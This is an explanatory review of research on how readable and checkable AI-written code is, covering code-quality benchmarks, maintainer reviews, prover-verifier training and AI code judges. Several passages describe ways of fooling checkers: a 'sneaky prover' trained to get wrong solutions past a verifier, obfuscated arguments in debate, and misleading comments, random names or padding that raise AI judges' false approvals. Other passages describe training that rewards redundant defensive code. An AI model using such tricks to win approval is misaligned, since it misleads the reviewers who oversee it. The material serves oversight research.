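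| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 8.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 10.7% |
| Human projects | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |

OpenAI's models improved on both scores with each release, while Anthropic's Opus models got slightly worse. More capable models therefore don't necessarily write more readable or less readable code. Both companies have since released stronger models.

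Instructions also affect how readable a model's code is. Orlanski and colleagues prompted agents to avoid huge functions, heavy nesting, unusual defensive checks and needless comments. Their main comparison covers three OpenAI models.

| Model | Erosion, basic → quality prompt | Verbosity, basic → quality prompt | Checkpoints passed, basic → quality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
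| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

With this prompt, GPT 5.5's code was less eroded than the average human project and nearly as concise. The figures of 2.0 and 2.3 therefore apply to agents whose prompts didn't ask for readable code.

The prompt mainly improved the code the agents started with. After that, quality generally declined about as fast as before, although GPT 5.4's code improved between the first and last checkpoints. A second prompt, which asked agents to plan before writing, improved quality less. The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12 percent.

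GPT 5.5 also passed fewer checkpoints with the quality prompt, 18 instead of 29. The drop could be due to chance, and the other two models lost little or nothing. But it might mean that making code cleaner makes it somewhat less correct.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*SlopCodeBench* leaves people out, whereas most teams edit and review what an agent writes. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 open-source projects on GitHub that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. Developers can save a file of instructions for Cursor with their code, and the researchers used the date of the first such file as the adoption date.

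Most growing projects become more complex even without Cursor, so He and colleagues matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones that hadn't adopted it. The matched projects used the same programming language, and their recent activity suggested a similar chance of adopting Cursor. They compared the groups using difference-in-differences, which measures the change in one group against the change in the other. For example, if complexity rose by 60 percent in the adopting projects and by 13 percent in the matched ones, the estimated effect of Cursor would be 1.60 ÷ 1.13 ≈ 1.416, an increase of about 42 percent.

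Those two growth rates are invented, but the result matches the study's estimate. Adopting Cursor raised projects' total Cognitive Complexity by 41.6 percent and warnings from an automatic code checker by 30.3 percent, and both increases lasted. Developers also added much more code at first, but this gain disappeared after two months.

To conclude that Cursor caused the effects, we have to assume that the two groups would have developed in parallel without it. Nobody can test this directly, but He and colleagues checked that the groups had not already begun to diverge in the months before adoption. The effects were also stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files had written most of the commits, which we would expect if Cursor was the cause. A hidden difference between the groups could still bias the result, for instance if teams tend to adopt Cursor just before they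 start complicated work.

Cognitive Complexity adds up over a whole project, so a project that doubles in size with equally simple code doubles its score. The 41.6 percent increase therefore doesn't mean that a typical function became 41.6 percent harder to read. In a second analysis with stronger controls for how each project grew, Cursor raised complexity by about 9 percent and had no significant effect on warnings, so most of the increase seems to come from having more code.

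The study also can't show whether a particular AI-written change is harder to review than a human one. The researchers had monthly totals for each project and didn't know who or what had written each line, or which AI model Cursor had used. Some of the matched projects probably used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time rather than with work done without AI. The data end in August 2025, and agents have changed a lot since.

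### Studies in which AI code looks simpler

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (September 2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, came to almost the opposite conclusion about complexity. The article extends their 2025 conference paper. They took 787,562 functions that people had written for open-source projects and gave three AI models the opening line and description of each one. Each model then wrote its own version of every function.

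| Language | Lines per function, human → AI | Cyclomatic complexity, human → AI | Complexity per line, human → AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 → 6.6 | 4.0 → 2.5 | 0.32 → 0.38 |
| Java | 14.1 → 7.8 | 3.7 → 2.2 | 0.26 → 0.28 |
| C | 26.4 → 11.4 | 6.0 → 3.3 | 0.23 → 0.29 |

The AI versions were about half as long and had far fewer branches. In Python and Java, their function names were also slightly longer, which often means they are more descriptive.

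Human and AI code are about equally complex per line, and the main difference is that the AI functions are shorter. The last column, calculated from the study's averages, seems to reverse the result and show AI code as more complex per line. Orlanski and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same. But cyclomatic complexity starts at 1 even for a function without decisions, which inflates the per-line figure for short functions. If only decisions are counted, human Python code has about 24 per hundred lines and AI code has 22. The figures are 19 and 16 for Java, and 19 and 20 for C.

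The AI-written functions may be shorter because they do less. Improta and colleagues think the models left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. The models had little chance to include them, since the descriptions they were given were only about 25 to 40 words long and can't have covered everything the original functions did. The researchers compared the functions using analysis tools and didn't run them, so they don't know how many of the AI versions would have worked. Code can score as simpler because it is incomplete, as with the leap-year function that omits the rule about years divisible by 400.

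Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* that AI code has fewer bugs. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solve programming problems from APPS, the collection that Wen and colleagues also used. They ran SonarQube, an automatic code checker, on the model's solutions and on human ones. SonarQube flagged far fewer bugs in the AI solutions and estimated that most of their problems would take less time to fix.

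A "bug" in this study is a warning from SonarQube, which examines a program's text without running it and can't determine whether the program solves the intended problem. When the researchers ran a sample of 15 solutions of each kind, all 15 human solutions passed, but only 8 of the AI solutions written without examples did. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on human solutions produced the fewest SonarQube warnings, but only 7 of its 15 solutions passed.

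The human solutions are also a low standard for style, because they came from programming websites, where people mostly need a program that passes the tests and may never expect anyone to maintain it.

### Why the results disagree

The studies compare different kinds of code.

| Study | What the AI did | Human code used for comparison | Result for AI code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlanski and colleagues | Extended its own program over several stages | Maintained Python projects | More repetitive, with more concentrated complexity |
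| He and colleagues | Worked alongside developers for months | Similar projects without Cursor | Higher total complexity, mostly from more code |
| Improta and colleagues | Wrote one function from a short description | The original function | Shorter, with fewer branches |
| Molison and colleagues | Solved one self-contained problem | Solutions from programming websites | Fewer warnings, but more wrong answers |

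Task length probably explains much of the disagreement. A model writing a single function has little opportunity to duplicate code or bury new logic in old code. In *SlopCodeBench*, most of the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which nearly doubled between the first and last checkpoints, a change that a study of isolated functions can't detect.

For Python and Java, Improta and colleagues used GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, none of which is close to current models. For C, they replaced GPT-3.5 with gpt-oss-20B, a newer OpenAI model. On a sample of 2,000 of the Python and Java tasks, gpt-oss-20B wrote longer functions than GPT-3.5 had. Newer models may therefore write longer code than the older ones, whose code looked simple because it was short.

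The result can also depend on the measure, since averages per function and totals per project can lead to opposite conclusions. Erosion treats any function with a cyclomatic complexity of 10 or less as simple, so most of the functions in Improta and colleagues' data, whether written by humans or AI, could only lower a program's erosion score.

A fairer test would give people and current agents the same task in the same project. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to have agents fix problems that developers fixed before 2021, then compare the two sets of changes. The researchers have not published results yet.

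### What maintainers will accept

Maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project, can judge qualities of code that a complexity score doesn't measure. In an experiment published in March 2026, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for the well-known Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each was an attempt at a task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects that grades solutions with automatic tests. The main results include only pull requests that passed those tests.

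The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. To measure their strictness, the researchers also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of these, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still an average of 24 percentage points lower than their pass rates on the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

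Poor readability accounts for only part of that gap. For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason:

- The change didn't solve the problem or had a bug.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two are about what the code does, and people reading the code caught faults that the automatic tests had missed. Only the third is about how the code is written, and it includes local conventions that don't affect how hard the code is to follow.

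The balance between these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without properly solving the problem. More of Claude Opus 4's failures were due to quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models. In *SlopCodeBench*, the later GPT 5.4 and 5.5 scored better than Anthropic's models, so neither company's code is consistently cleaner.

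The experiment put the models at a disadvantage by giving them only one attempt, whereas a developer whose change is rejected normally gets comments and tries again. The researchers think better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. The tasks were also small, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average, so the results offer little evidence about the large pull requests that reviewers find hardest. The researchers also caution that models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 might produce different results.

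### Training on running code and redundant checks

A common complaint about AI code is that it checks for problems that can't occur. Some programmers think this is because of how developers train the models. For example, a function might look up a price in a table called `prices`.

```python
def get_price(item):
    return prices[item]
```

If the item isn't in the table, Python raises an exception, an error that stops the program unless other code handles it. A more defensive version handles the error where it occurs.

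```python
def get_price(item):
    try:
        return prices[item]
    except KeyError:
        return 0
```

Suppose a typo elsewhere in the program makes it look up the price of an "aple". The first version crashes, and someone fixes the typo, but the second returns 0, so the shop charges nothing for the apple.

Suppose a model is rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests. If the tests only look up items that are in the table, both versions earn the reward, and the extra lines don't reduce it. If a test happens to look up a missing item while checking something else, the first version crashes and earns nothing, but the second may still pass. The defensive version therefore does at least as well unless a test specifically requires the error. Over many rounds of training, the model would learn to add such checks everywhere.

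Redundant checks add branches to read, and reviewers have to work out whether each one can ever matter. The checks can also hide bugs from tests, as in the example. *Beware LLMs pathological guardrailing*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a similar function that returns 0 when a database query fails, so a failed query looks the same as a real value of 0.

Several experienced programmers have noticed that models write overly defensive code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) wrote that reinforcement learning had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions". *The Coming Loop* (2026) adds that models tend to guard against a failure at the point where it occurs, when the better fix may be to make the bad data impossible. It also says that agents working unsupervised for half an hour or more produce worse code than the previous autumn's tools, which involved people more often.

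*RLPF* (2026), a paper on training models to write faster programs, also supports the first step of the argument, that training rewards correctness and little else. It describes the rewards used for code as mostly separating correct from incorrect programs. He et al. suggest that such training may be why Cursor made projects more complex, but they didn't test this.

The rest of the argument lacks direct evidence. The obvious way to find out is to count redundant checks in a model's code before and after training on tests, and none of these sources does that. Improta and colleagues' results fit the idea loosely, since they think their mostly older models left out too many checks. But those models also worked from very short descriptions, which could explain the missing checks.

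In *SlopCodeBench*, duplication in the agents' code nearly doubled over the checkpoints, while the density of wasteful patterns, which include some unnecessary checks, rose by only 0.3 percent. This suggests that redundant checks don't explain why the code gets worse, though they might make it more verbose from the start.

OpenAI's models also became less verbose from GPT 5.2 Codex to GPT 5.5, and the quality prompt cut verbosity by roughly 30 percent in the three OpenAI models in the main comparison. If training on tests does encourage needless code, developers and users can evidently counteract at least some of it, but it is less clear whether they can do so without making the code less correct.

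## Can correct code from stronger models stay readable?

Asking for cleaner code can't remove difficulty that comes from the problem itself. If most of the difficulty in AI-written code comes from how models write it, developers could train them to avoid it. But correct programs will get harder to check as models take on harder work if most of the difficulty comes from the problems.

### Essence and accident

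In *No Silver Bullet*, Fred Brooks (1986) described the essential part of software as its design, meaning the data, the algorithms and how the parts fit together. The design stays the same whatever language a programmer uses. He called the difficulties of expressing it for a real machine "accidents". (Ruven Brooks, who studied how people read programs, is a different person.)

Brooks thought programmers had already removed the worst accidental difficulties. High-level languages let them write about operations and data instead of a machine's registers and bits, and most observers credited these languages with raising productivity at least fivefold. Removing a share *a* of the work multiplies productivity by 1 / (1 − *a*), so if a fivefold gain came entirely from removing accidental work, at least four-fifths of the earlier effort was accidental. Another tenfold gain would require nine-tenths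 of the remaining effort to be accidental, which Brooks doubted.

He gave several reasons why so much complexity remains. Programmers turn repeated parts into a single function, so a bigger program has more distinct parts, which interact. Software also has to conform to other people's often arbitrary rules and systems, such as the leap-year rules.

In *Out of the Tar Pit*, Moseley and Marks (2006) accept the distinction but think much of the complexity in large systems is accidental. They count complexity as essential only if it is part of the problem as users see it, so a loop counter can't be essential if the users have never heard of one.

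They mainly blame state, which is information that a program stores and later changes. Each extra True-or-False flag doubles the number of possible combinations, so ten flags allow 1,024. Testing the program in one state shows nothing about how it behaves in the others. Here is an example similar to one of theirs.

```python
saved = {}

def delivery_price(town):
    if town not in saved:
        saved[town] = distance_to(town)
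    return 3 + saved[town] / 10
```

The function saves each distance because `distance_to` is slow. Without the saved distances, it would be much simpler:

```python
def delivery_price(town):
    return 3 + distance_to(town) / 10
```

If the warehouse moves, the longer version keeps charging for the old distances until someone restarts the program. A reviewer has to think of this case, because a test that starts with a new run of the program won't reveal it.

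Moseley and Marks concede that real systems need some accidental complexity, mostly for speed. They recommend keeping it separate from the main logic, so that the system would still give the right answers without it, only more slowly. A reviewer could check the simple logic first, then the code that makes it faster.

Neither paper measured how much complexity is accidental. Brooks argued from past gains in productivity, and Moseley and Marks from a classification of what users need. Both papers are about building whole systems, which involves much more than reviewing code.

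### How much checking the clearest version would need

For code review, it is useful to compare a program with the clearest correct program that does the same job. If reviewers need 30 minutes to check a model's program reliably but would need only 20 for the clearest version, rewriting the program can cut their review time by at most a third.

It is easier to show that code is needlessly hard to check than to show that it has to be hard. If people can check a rewritten version faster and just as accurately, some of the original difficulty was accidental. Failing to find such a version doesn't prove that the difficulty is essential, because a clearer one may still exist.

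### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether a model's work can stay easy to check as the model becomes more accurate. They used school math problems, such as working out a father's age from his daughter's. One language model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. The verifier stood in for people checking a system more capable than themselves.

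The prover had two roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and the sneaky prover had to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. Each round of training had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples that included the work of provers from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised both roles against that verifier through reinforcement learning.

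Both models then started again from their original versions, but the verifier's new examples included the latest prover's tricks. This made a trick that had worked in one round less likely to work in the next.

The prover's reward depended on how far the verifier's score for a solution was above the average for a batch of attempts at the same problem. Any solution that wasn't above average earned −1. A solution that scored 0.8 above average earned the following:

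| Role | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sneaky | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Training only approximates an ideal with two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover is always correct and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one written to fool it.

For comparison, the researchers trained the prover with a reward for correct answers alone. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right.

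*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) tested solutions on 75 people, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. According to OpenAI's summary, they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. With the helpful prover, people's accuracy and speed improved over the rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems.

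The sneaky prover's early solutions often had several obvious errors, while later ones tended to have a small flaw in otherwise sound reasoning. People became worse at spotting the mistakes, but this result comes from a pilot study with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it.

The method also seems to need a verifier of the right size. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool when the two had equal power. Solutions were hard to follow in both cases, though Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

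### The cost in accuracy

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model rewarded for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracy at 60 percent for the legible model and 80 percent for the correctness-only model.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their experiment overstated how much accuracy is lost by making solutions easy to check, because the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and having a second model rewrite the solution so people can check it. Kim and Lee built such a pair, in which the second model, the translator, learned to keep the solver's answer while convincing a verifier.

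| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Solver rewarded for correctness alone | 57.0% |
| Same solver with a translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The pair lost almost no accuracy because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time. The single model's low score may exaggerate the pair's advantage. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single model had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which could explain much of the drop. They used small, old models, again on school mathematics, and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

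A translator would have a harder task with code than with school problems. The answer to a school problem is usually a single number, so it is easy to check that a translation has kept it. A program has an answer for every possible input, so a rewritten program could match the original on every test but differ on untested inputs. However, a team could discard the original and run the readable version, and then only the readable version would have to be correct.

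### Does cleaner code become less correct?

Nobody appears to have repeated this training on programs and tested the results with human reviewers. The closest evidence comes mostly from automatic quality scores.

Kadam ran thirteen current models on the same benchmarks and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code. So stronger models don't have to write messier code. But the comparison provides little evidence about problems that only the strongest models can solve, where essential complexity would matter most.

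Kadam also tested whether ten techniques for improving code quality made programs less correct. On HumanEval+, a set of short problems, almost every technique lowered the share of correct programs from the two most accurate models. The largest drop, 9.94 percentage points, came from having a model repeatedly fix the problems reported by a code-checking tool. On contest problems published after the models' training data ended, no technique had an effect distinguishable from chance. Kadam concludes that much of the loss is specific to HumanEval+, which the models had probably seen in training.

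So correctness on new problems may fall little or not at all, but quality improved only modestly. A single request for better code barely changed complexity and increased the number of issues the code checker flagged. By contrast, the quality prompt in *SlopCodeBench* greatly reduced erosion.

An example from Robeyns and Aitchison shows a model removing accidental complexity once developers reward quality. The task was to add up the items in a list whose positions are Fibonacci numbers. A model rewarded for passing tests but not for quality wrote a loop like this, with names changed here for clarity:

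```python
total = 0
for i in positions:
    try:
        total += data[i]
    except IndexError:
        continue
```

The `try` guards against positions outside the list, but earlier lines had already excluded those. The model with the added quality reward wrote the equivalent of:

```python
total = sum(data[i] for i in positions)
```

Both programs give the same total, so the problem didn't require the extra lines. Even the tidier program could have been simpler, since it began with a special case for an empty list that the rest of the code already handled.

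### Splitting programs into parts

Before the RLHF experiment, some of the same researchers tried to make difficult programs easier for people to repair. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write solutions to programming problems and split them into smaller functions, each with a description of its task. They kept a split version only if its outputs matched the original's on the test cases. People therefore worked on programs that looked different but behaved the same on those tests.

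Thirty programmers spent a total of 177 hours repairing faulty programs for 30 problems. Eleven of the programmers were experts, including six olympiad medallists. The table shows how many of the repaired programs passed every test.

| Programmers | Original program | Split program |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |

Non-experts working with split programs did slightly better than experts working with the originals. They also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach an average test pass rate of 68 percent. Splitting helped mostly on hard problems and very little on easy ones.

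The choice of where to split a program mattered. The researchers measured how helpful a split was by adding up the program's quality over the whole repair session:

value = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

Suppose a program passes 40 percent of its tests at first, and someone fixes it completely 20 minutes into a 60-minute session. The value is 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 48. If the fix takes 40 minutes, the value is 0.4 × 40 + 1 × 20 = 36. A good split therefore gets people to a working program sooner.

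GPT-4 used examples of more and less helpful ways to split code into functions, along with people's comments, to criticise, revise and rank new splits. This worked better than a fixed rule, inspired by cyclomatic complexity, that moved every `if` and loop into its own function. In one example, the model put each special case in a separate function, and people quickly noticed that a special case was missing. Splitting the leap-year function in a similar way might expose its missing rule.

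When people intuitively predicted which of two splits would help more, they were right 49.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Developers who want to reward clarity may therefore need to measure how well people work with the code instead of asking them which version looks clearer.

These programs were much harder to repair than they needed to be. However, the task descriptions may have helped participants, not just the structure. Participants also knew that every program was faulty, so the study doesn't show whether splitting reduces false approvals. Wen and colleagues did test judgments of correctness, but with GPT-4 as the judge. On APPS problems, its accuracy rose from 10.2 to 42.9 percent.

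### Programs that machines discovered

Some AI systems search for programs that people haven't thought of, and the results can be surprisingly readable. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. The system found a short program that constructs a record-breaking solution to the cap set problem, where the goal is to choose as many points as possible from a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. In a related search, the researchers noticed a symmetry in the code and used it to find even better solutions.

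Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), produced a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. Google preferred this rule to one based on a neural network partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. These cases show that newly discovered programs can be easy to read, but they may not be typical, because people chose which programs to publish and use.

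AlphaDev, another Google DeepMind system from 2023, worked with individual machine instructions to make sorting faster. Part of one routine needed the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. An earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so the smaller of A and B was the smallest of all three. AlphaDev saved an instruction by comparing only A and B.

A reviewer who saw only that step might think the programmer had forgotten C. A comment saying that B is no larger than C at this point would remove most of the confusion without slowing the program down. Much of this difficulty arises because AlphaDev was rewarded for writing correct, fast code but not for explaining it. Some would remain even with such comments, because a reviewer would still have to follow individual machine instructions.

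### Clear code with a difficult justification

A program can be short and easy to follow even though its correctness depends on an argument that isn't in the code. This function, for example, tests whether an odd number greater than 1 is prime.

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return pow(2, n - 1, n) == 1
```

It raises 2 to the power n − 1, divides the result by n, and checks whether the remainder is 1. It gives the right answer for every odd number from 3 to 339, but wrongly reports that 341, which is 11 × 31, is prime. A reviewer could understand what the line calculates without knowing whether it is correct. Fermat's little theorem guarantees that every odd prime passes, but the code doesn't show why smaller non-primes fail or why 341 doesn't.

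A longer version follows the definition of a prime directly:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    for d in range(2, n):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

Anyone who knows what a prime number is can check this, so the shortest program isn't the clearest. As with the leap-year function, the wrong version has lower cyclomatic complexity (1 compared with 3).

For small numbers, the difficulty of the one-line test is accidental because the loop does the same job. But the loop would never finish on a prime with 600 digits. Programs that can test such large numbers rely on theorems that go well beyond the definition of a prime. Moseley and Marks would still call this complexity accidental, since the user asked only whether a number is prime. For a reviewer, it is essential as long as the program has to be fast and nobody knows a simpler method. Good names and comments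 can identify the theorem for the reviewer, but they can't shorten its proof. A computer-checked proof might spare the reviewer from checking it by hand.

### Obfuscated arguments

Splitting a difficult argument into simple steps doesn't always make it practical to check. Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) found this problem while testing debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people judging them. Two debaters defend different answers in front of a human judge. The honest debater is meant to point out the faulty step in the other's argument, so that the judge doesn't have to check all of it.

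In experiments where people debated each other, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing an error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with a question about a huge number's prime factors. A smaller number, such as 8,051, can also illustrate it.

The honest debater says that 8,051 isn't prime and supports this with the one-line test. The remainder isn't 1, as it would have to be for an odd prime. The dishonest debater says that 8,051 is prime and makes two claims:

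- No number from 2 to 45 divides it.
- No number from 46 to 89 divides it.

If both claims were true, 8,051 would be prime, because any non-prime of this size has a prime factor no larger than 89. The honest debater knows at least one claim is false but can't tell which from the test.

Here the judge can try all 88 divisions and find that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Barnes and Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, which has far too many possible factors to try. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range into smaller pieces, and almost every piece the judge checks will contain no factors. In an argument with 1,000 steps and one error, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the error. A correct argument of the same length would look almost identical to the judge, and a dishonest opponent could insist that it contained an error somewhere.

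Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the factoring example to defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments, where they could write misleading arguments that looked like honest ones. They had no solution in 2020. Researchers have since proposed new rules for debate that address the problem in theory, but it is less clear how well these would work in practice.

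A large program can present reviewers with a similar problem. It may consist of hundreds of short, well-named functions, each probably correct, with one subtle mistake somewhere among them. Making each function clearer saves time, but not enough if the reviewer can check only a few. Code has an advantage over the arguments in these debates, because a programmer who finds an input that gives the wrong output can trace it back to the mistake. The problem is therefore most serious when a program is too large to read and nobody has found a test that it fails.

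The factoring example also shows that the clearest version of a solution can be easy to check but hard to find. The equation 83 × 97 = 8,051 proves in one line that 8,051 isn't prime, and anyone can check it. RSA-2048 has an equally simple proof of this kind, but nobody has published its factors. Similarly, even a model rewarded for clarity might not produce the clearest version of its code.

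## Can AI reviewers, tests or proofs replace human reading?

Whether people can read code would matter less if something else could reliably check it. The main candidates are AI reviewers, tests and computer-checked proofs. AI reviewers also work by reading, so the code's appearance could mislead them as it does people.

### AI judges and the look of code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether AI judges change their verdict when a program looks different but works the same. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 contest problems, each with one correct and one wrong program written by people. They removed all comments and asked six models whether each program was correct. Then they made one of six changes and asked again:

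- a comment implying that an expert wrote the code
- a comment implying that a beginner wrote it
- the comment "correct code"
- comments that misdescribe what the code does
- variable names replaced with 24 random letters
- an added function that the program never uses

The table shows how two of these changes affected the false approval rate for Python, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

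| Judge | Unchanged | "Correct code" comment | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 41.9% | 18.1% |

Comments that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect, reducing the share of correct Python programs that GPT-4o approved from 85 percent to 61 percent.

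The result for random names is the most surprising, since such names are meaningless to a reader. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, names of a single random letter made the judge slightly stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised the false approval rate from 36.5 to 53.4 percent. These changes would probably make the code harder for people to read. If developers used such a judge to reward a model during training, the model could get approval by padding its programs.

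Moon and colleagues also told the judge to write test cases before giving a verdict. This reduced some of the effects, but the "correct code" comment still raised false approvals from 30 to 37 percent. The judge's accuracy on unchanged programs fell from 72 to 67 percent.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) changed what an AI judge was told about the code without changing the code itself. The judge had to choose the better of two programs, A and B. In some trials, a short note described each program. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose correctly between two solutions to a programming problem.

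| Description of program A | Accuracy when A is correct | Accuracy when B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| Revised for clarity and correctness | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 76.4% | 66.9% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% |

The first two descriptions made the judge more likely to choose A, whether or not it was correct, while the third made it less likely to. Some of this may be reasonable, because a program that someone has revised for correctness is more likely to be correct. But the judge could also read the code, and a pull request can easily include a false claim like this. A larger GPT model's accuracy in choosing between unit tests also fell, from 77 to 63 percent, when a note said the correct answer had rich formatting and trivia.

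The AI judges tested therefore also showed the human weakness. The judges in Moon and colleagues' study date from 2024 and early 2025, and two of the three in *Bias in the Loop* have only 3 or 4 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with the strongest current models, which may be harder to sway.

### Do atoms of confusion confuse language models?

*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* compared a model's reaction to atoms of confusion with programmers' brain activity. The researchers measured the model's perplexity, which is high when the model finds a piece of text unexpected. For a sequence of n tokens to which the model assigns a total probability of P,

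perplexity = (1 / P)^(1/n)

If a model gives the next two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, P is 1/16 and the perplexity is √16 = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from four equally likely options.

The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had higher perplexity at the atoms than at the equivalent plain code. The human data came from an earlier experiment that recorded electrical activity at the scalp while programmers read similar snippets. Where the model's perplexity was higher, the programmers tended to show a stronger brain response of a kind linked to unexpected but plausible text. But a model can have high perplexity at a line and still work out correctly what the line does.

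van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?*, looked for actual errors in a pilot study of C++ code. They asked GPT-5.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3.5 to predict the output of programs with and without an atom. Writing a number in base 8, which misled people more than any other atom, also caused the largest drop. GPT-5.3 got all five plain programs right but only two of the five with the atom. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from five to four. Other patterns that mislead people, such as `x++` inside a larger statement, made no difference to any of the models. With five programs per pattern, only a large effect would show up reliably.

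Two of the models almost always explained correctly what code does, whether or not it contained an atom. An AI reviewer's fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that it has traced the code correctly. The models were also good at rewriting most of the atoms as plain code, so a team could have an AI simplify code before a person reviews it.

### AI critics in 2024

An AI reviewer can find more bugs than a person even if the code's appearance sometimes misleads it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared OpenAI's contract reviewers with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out problems in code.

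The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which should have put the critics at a disadvantage. Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

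McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that people made fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know the libraries the code used, and some of the bugs were simply hard to find. Better names or layout would only partly solve the problems of unfamiliar code and short reviews.

The critics also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include both the real bug and false claims. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments instead of writing their own from scratch, their reviews covered about as many problems as the critic's and contained fewer false claims. The code was short, though, and inserted bugs may differ from the ones models make on their own.

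Other models of that period were much less reliable when they had to accept or reject a program. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 492 AI-written programs, of which slightly fewer than half were correct. It judged 68.5 percent of them correctly. It also rejected more than half of a second set of 164 programs, all of which were correct.

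### Missed bugs and false alarms in 2026

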